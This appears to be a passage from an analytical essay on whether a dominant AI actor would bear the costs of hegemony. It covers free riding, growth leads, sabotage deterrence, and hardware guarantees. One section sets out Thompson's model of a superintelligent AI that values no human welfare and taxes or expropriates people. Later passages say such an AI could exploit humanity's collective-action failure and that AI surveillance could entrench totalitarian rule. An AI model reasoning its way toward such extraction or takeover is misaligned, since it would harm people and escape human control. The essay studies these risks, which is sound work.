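These rows are illustrative, and nobody has estimated which is closest to the truth. Nuclear deterrence may resemble the top row, because a state that can already destroy any attacker gains little from more warheads. Searching for hidden software flaws might resemble the bottom row if cheaper searches keep finding flaws worth fixing.

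The result also depends on the ally having the same costs as the dominant actor. If only the dominant actor can use the cheaper technology, the ally has even less reason to contribute. But if the ally can copy a finished system and supply security for less than 0.05 a unit, it will want more total security than the dominant actor does and will end up paying for all of it.

Security often depends on rivals' forces, which the table omits. Suppose the actor needs four units of defence for each unit of its rivals' forces, and the rivals always spend 5.

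| Who has the cheaper technology? | Rivals' forces | Defence needed | Dominant actor's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the dominant actor | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| The dominant actor and its rivals | 50 | 200 | 20 |

The saving lasts only while the actor keeps its lead. When the rivals catch up, Gilpin's mechanism raises the actor's spending from 2 to 20, although no ally has cut its contribution.

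### Will the lead grow or leak away?

Forethought's essay describes how a leader's income might grow faster than its rivals'. If a country has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and robots to do physical work, it can turn output directly into more labour. That labour produces more output, and growth may keep speeding up. The essay notes that most economists don't expect AGI to raise growth significantly.

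In the essay's simplest equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two blocs begin with 60% and 40% of world output and neither trade with nor copy each other. The larger bloc has 86% of world output by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. Its cost of staying ahead of the smaller bloc would fall relative to its income, which is the opposite of what Gilpin expected.

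A country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world alone, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AGI could raise its share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so an alliance might outgrow the rest instead.

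The most convincing objection to this argument is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, but followers can take apart a robot, steal a design or train their own models on the answers of the leader's models. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreigners build things, and most of the new robots would be abroad.

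To stop this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through such a concerted effort. A small group that had seized power, or an alliance determined to outgrow its authoritarian rivals, might accept the lost profits.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets or be able to spy on the project from within. The commenter thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

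That proviso matters because rivals may not wait. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one of them a strategic monopoly, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, the cost of becoming dominant rises sharply as the goal gets closer, and rivals impose the extra cost, as they did on earlier hegemons.

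*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles at data centres, which would be dangerously unstable. Sabotage is also mainly useful against a state that has not yet gained a strategic monopoly, since a state that already had one could presumably stop or deter the saboteurs.

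*Will there be an AI hegemon?* treats whether a hegemon emerges as a question of whether one actor can grow faster than the others can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first, but they failed after a slowdown gave unlikely partners time to unite against them. By this reasoning, a ten-year transition to superintelligence is much less likely to produce a hegemon than a very fast one.

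*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, adds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would need to apply it to specific tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives.

Open models have so far followed closed ones within months, which supports those who expect dominance to stay costly. But this happened while people still directed most AI research, companies published much of what they learned, and governments let them sell access widely. It is weak evidence about a leader that automates its research and keeps the results secret.

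### What would the leader still need?

In the earlier example, Little could ignore Big's threat to stop protecting it, because defending Little cost Big 3 a year and abandoning it would lose Big 5 on average. A lead in AI could change both numbers. If Big needs Little less and would lose only 10 from its fall instead of 50, abandoning Little loses Big 1 on average and saves 3, so Little should take the threat seriously. But if AI also cuts the cost of defending Little from 3 to 0.3, the average loss of 1 is again larger than the saving. AI may make military protection so cheap that a threat to withdraw it isn't believable, but then the hegemon also has little reason to complain about the cost.

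A digital service is much easier to withdraw, because the supplier can restore it later. But threatening to withdraw it achieves little if a good open model is only a few months behind and the customer can wait.

Other countries can also withhold things that a dominant AI actor needs. Forethought points out that no country can make advanced chips alone. Hendrycks and colleagues worry especially about America's dependence on Taiwan and recommend building chip factories in the United States. Data centres also need electricity and land, so other countries gain leverage if they host them.

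This leverage may not last. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output before the cutoff would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also refuse any trade deal that let the others catch up. In the long run it might not need foreign territory either, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth and a leader in space could collect some of the rest.

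Other states' consent is harder to replace, at least while they can still fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses governments' fear of "trampling", in which a state with sole possession of powerful AI uses it to undermine their country's survival. A government with that fear has reason to withhold chips, join an opposing coalition or attack early.

The leader could try to reassure such governments by sharing its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would let another state run the leader's model privately and irrevocably. This would make a promise to share believable and could help win their consent, but the leader could no longer threaten to withdraw that model, so it would lose some of its power to make others pay.

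A firm needs even more from others, including courts, electricity, investors and a government that leaves it alone. Forethought considers how one company might escape this dependence. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But the essay originally estimated that such capital would take about a year to double after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. A later note in the essay calls faster doubling more plausible, but the government would still have strong reasons to intervene before the company finished. A dominant firm that stayed under its government's control could charge its customers but would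 have no power to tax them.

### An AI system that taxes

A singleton can make others pay because, by definition, it has the power to tax. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how much a superintelligent AI would take if it gave no weight to human welfare and wanted something people produce, such as zinc.

If no government can punish the AI and people have nowhere to flee, it chooses between stealing everything and taxing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stealing brings it 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing much. Taxing brings it 40 every year. The AI taxes if income next year is worth at least two-thirds as much to it as the same income now:

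(100 − 40) / (100 − 10) = 0.67

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough for this, because it has no natural lifespan. He borrows the reasoning from Olson's later work on autocrats, who have an "encompassing interest" in their subjects' output because they take a share of it. People get nothing in return for the tax in Thompson's model, whereas Olson's ruler also supplies order, because order raises output. A ruler who takes 40% of any extra output will spend another dollar on order as long as it adds at least $2.50 to output. The subjects' taxes then cover the cost of their protection and leave the ruler a profit.

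People have a little more power if there are several AI rulers and people can move some of their production from one ruler to another, because each ruler then has a reason to take less. Thompson argues that even if an AI has only one chance to take anything, people could produce just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to pay for it in advance. The worst outcome in his model requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

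The argument depends on the AI continuing to need human work. Thompson replies that even an AI better than people at everything would leave dull work to them and save its computing power for harder problems. That gives human work some value, but not necessarily more than the land and energy people use. A patient AI would also have good reason to invest in machines that replace people.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might do enormous damage as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. He suggests people could bribe it to do less damage, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

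Ruling might have internal costs even for a machine. Bostrom notes that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that an AI might hold back from seizing everything because it couldn't control the other AI systems it would need to do so. A commenter on *Will there be an AI hegemon?* instead expects copies of one AI to coordinate much better than people do, which would remove one of the old limits on the size of organisations. Upkeep costs depend heavily on which view is right, and that depends on whether the copies share the same goals.

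### Would free riders wear it down?

A dominant AI actor wouldn't necessarily exhaust itself by protecting everyone who refused to pay. Free riding alone can't push its spending above the level it would choose if no one else contributed. If other pressures made the cost too high, the actor could supply less.

The people who depended on the protection would then suffer first. Joseph Nye used the term "Kindleberger trap" for the danger that a leading power will fail to supply global public goods. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) uses the term in describing today's mix of great-power conflict and missing leadership. A hegemon that retreats may remain the strongest power, so its retreat doesn't necessarily free anyone.

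Rule by force doesn't fit the free-rider theory, because a farmer who hides grain from a tyrant is resisting a tax, not enjoying a shared good without paying for it. Resistance can still be expensive for the ruler. The United States spent more than $2 trillion on its war in Afghanistan, whose economy was less than a thousandth the size of America's, and the Taliban still returned to power in 2021.

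Earlier rulers relied on soldiers and clerks who needed pay and could refuse orders. AI could replace them, making resistance much less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if its security technology could prevent every internal challenge. A singleton would also have no rivals to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Gilpin expected a hegemon's costs to rise mainly because of such rivals.

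Free riding could even help a dominant AI actor, because stopping the AI would be a public good for everyone else. Thompson's model treats humanity as a single player that punishes the AI whenever that costs less than the harm. Suppose instead that ten equal states would each lose 10 to the AI, and that punishing it would cost 30. Punishment would save them 100 in total, but no state would spend 30 to save itself 10. One state would act alone only if it expected to bear more than 30% of the harm. If copies of an AI coordinate easily while its opponents free-ride on each other, the AI has the advantage, according to the theory of collective action.

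Opponents can avoid part of this problem by paying for protection that mostly benefits themselves. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled forces, regardless of who wins the race to AGI. A country has a reason to do this even if no other country does.

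### When would the old pattern return?

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures. According to geopolitic.ro's summary (2025), centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States in "The New '90s", while other countries trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China.

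The claim that the hegemon pays more than its share fits "The New '90s" best. A state with subnuclear dominance would still have allies that set their own budgets, as the United States did in the 1990s. Those allies would free ride if the leader itself wanted the protection and could not easily exclude them from it. But the American defence burden fell during that decade because the main rival had disappeared. Rising costs fit "Cold War 2" better, since they require rivals whose strength grows faster than the leader's income. A leader could face rising costs and pay more than its share in the same period, but the conditions that favour one tend to weaken the other.

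The leader could make its allies pay unless it still needed them or would lose more than it saved by abandoning them. A strategic monopoly would remove most of that need. A firm would then face free-riding only on benefits it couldn't sell, such as software fixes that anyone can install. An AI system would face it only if it wanted order among people for its own reasons and let them decide what to contribute.
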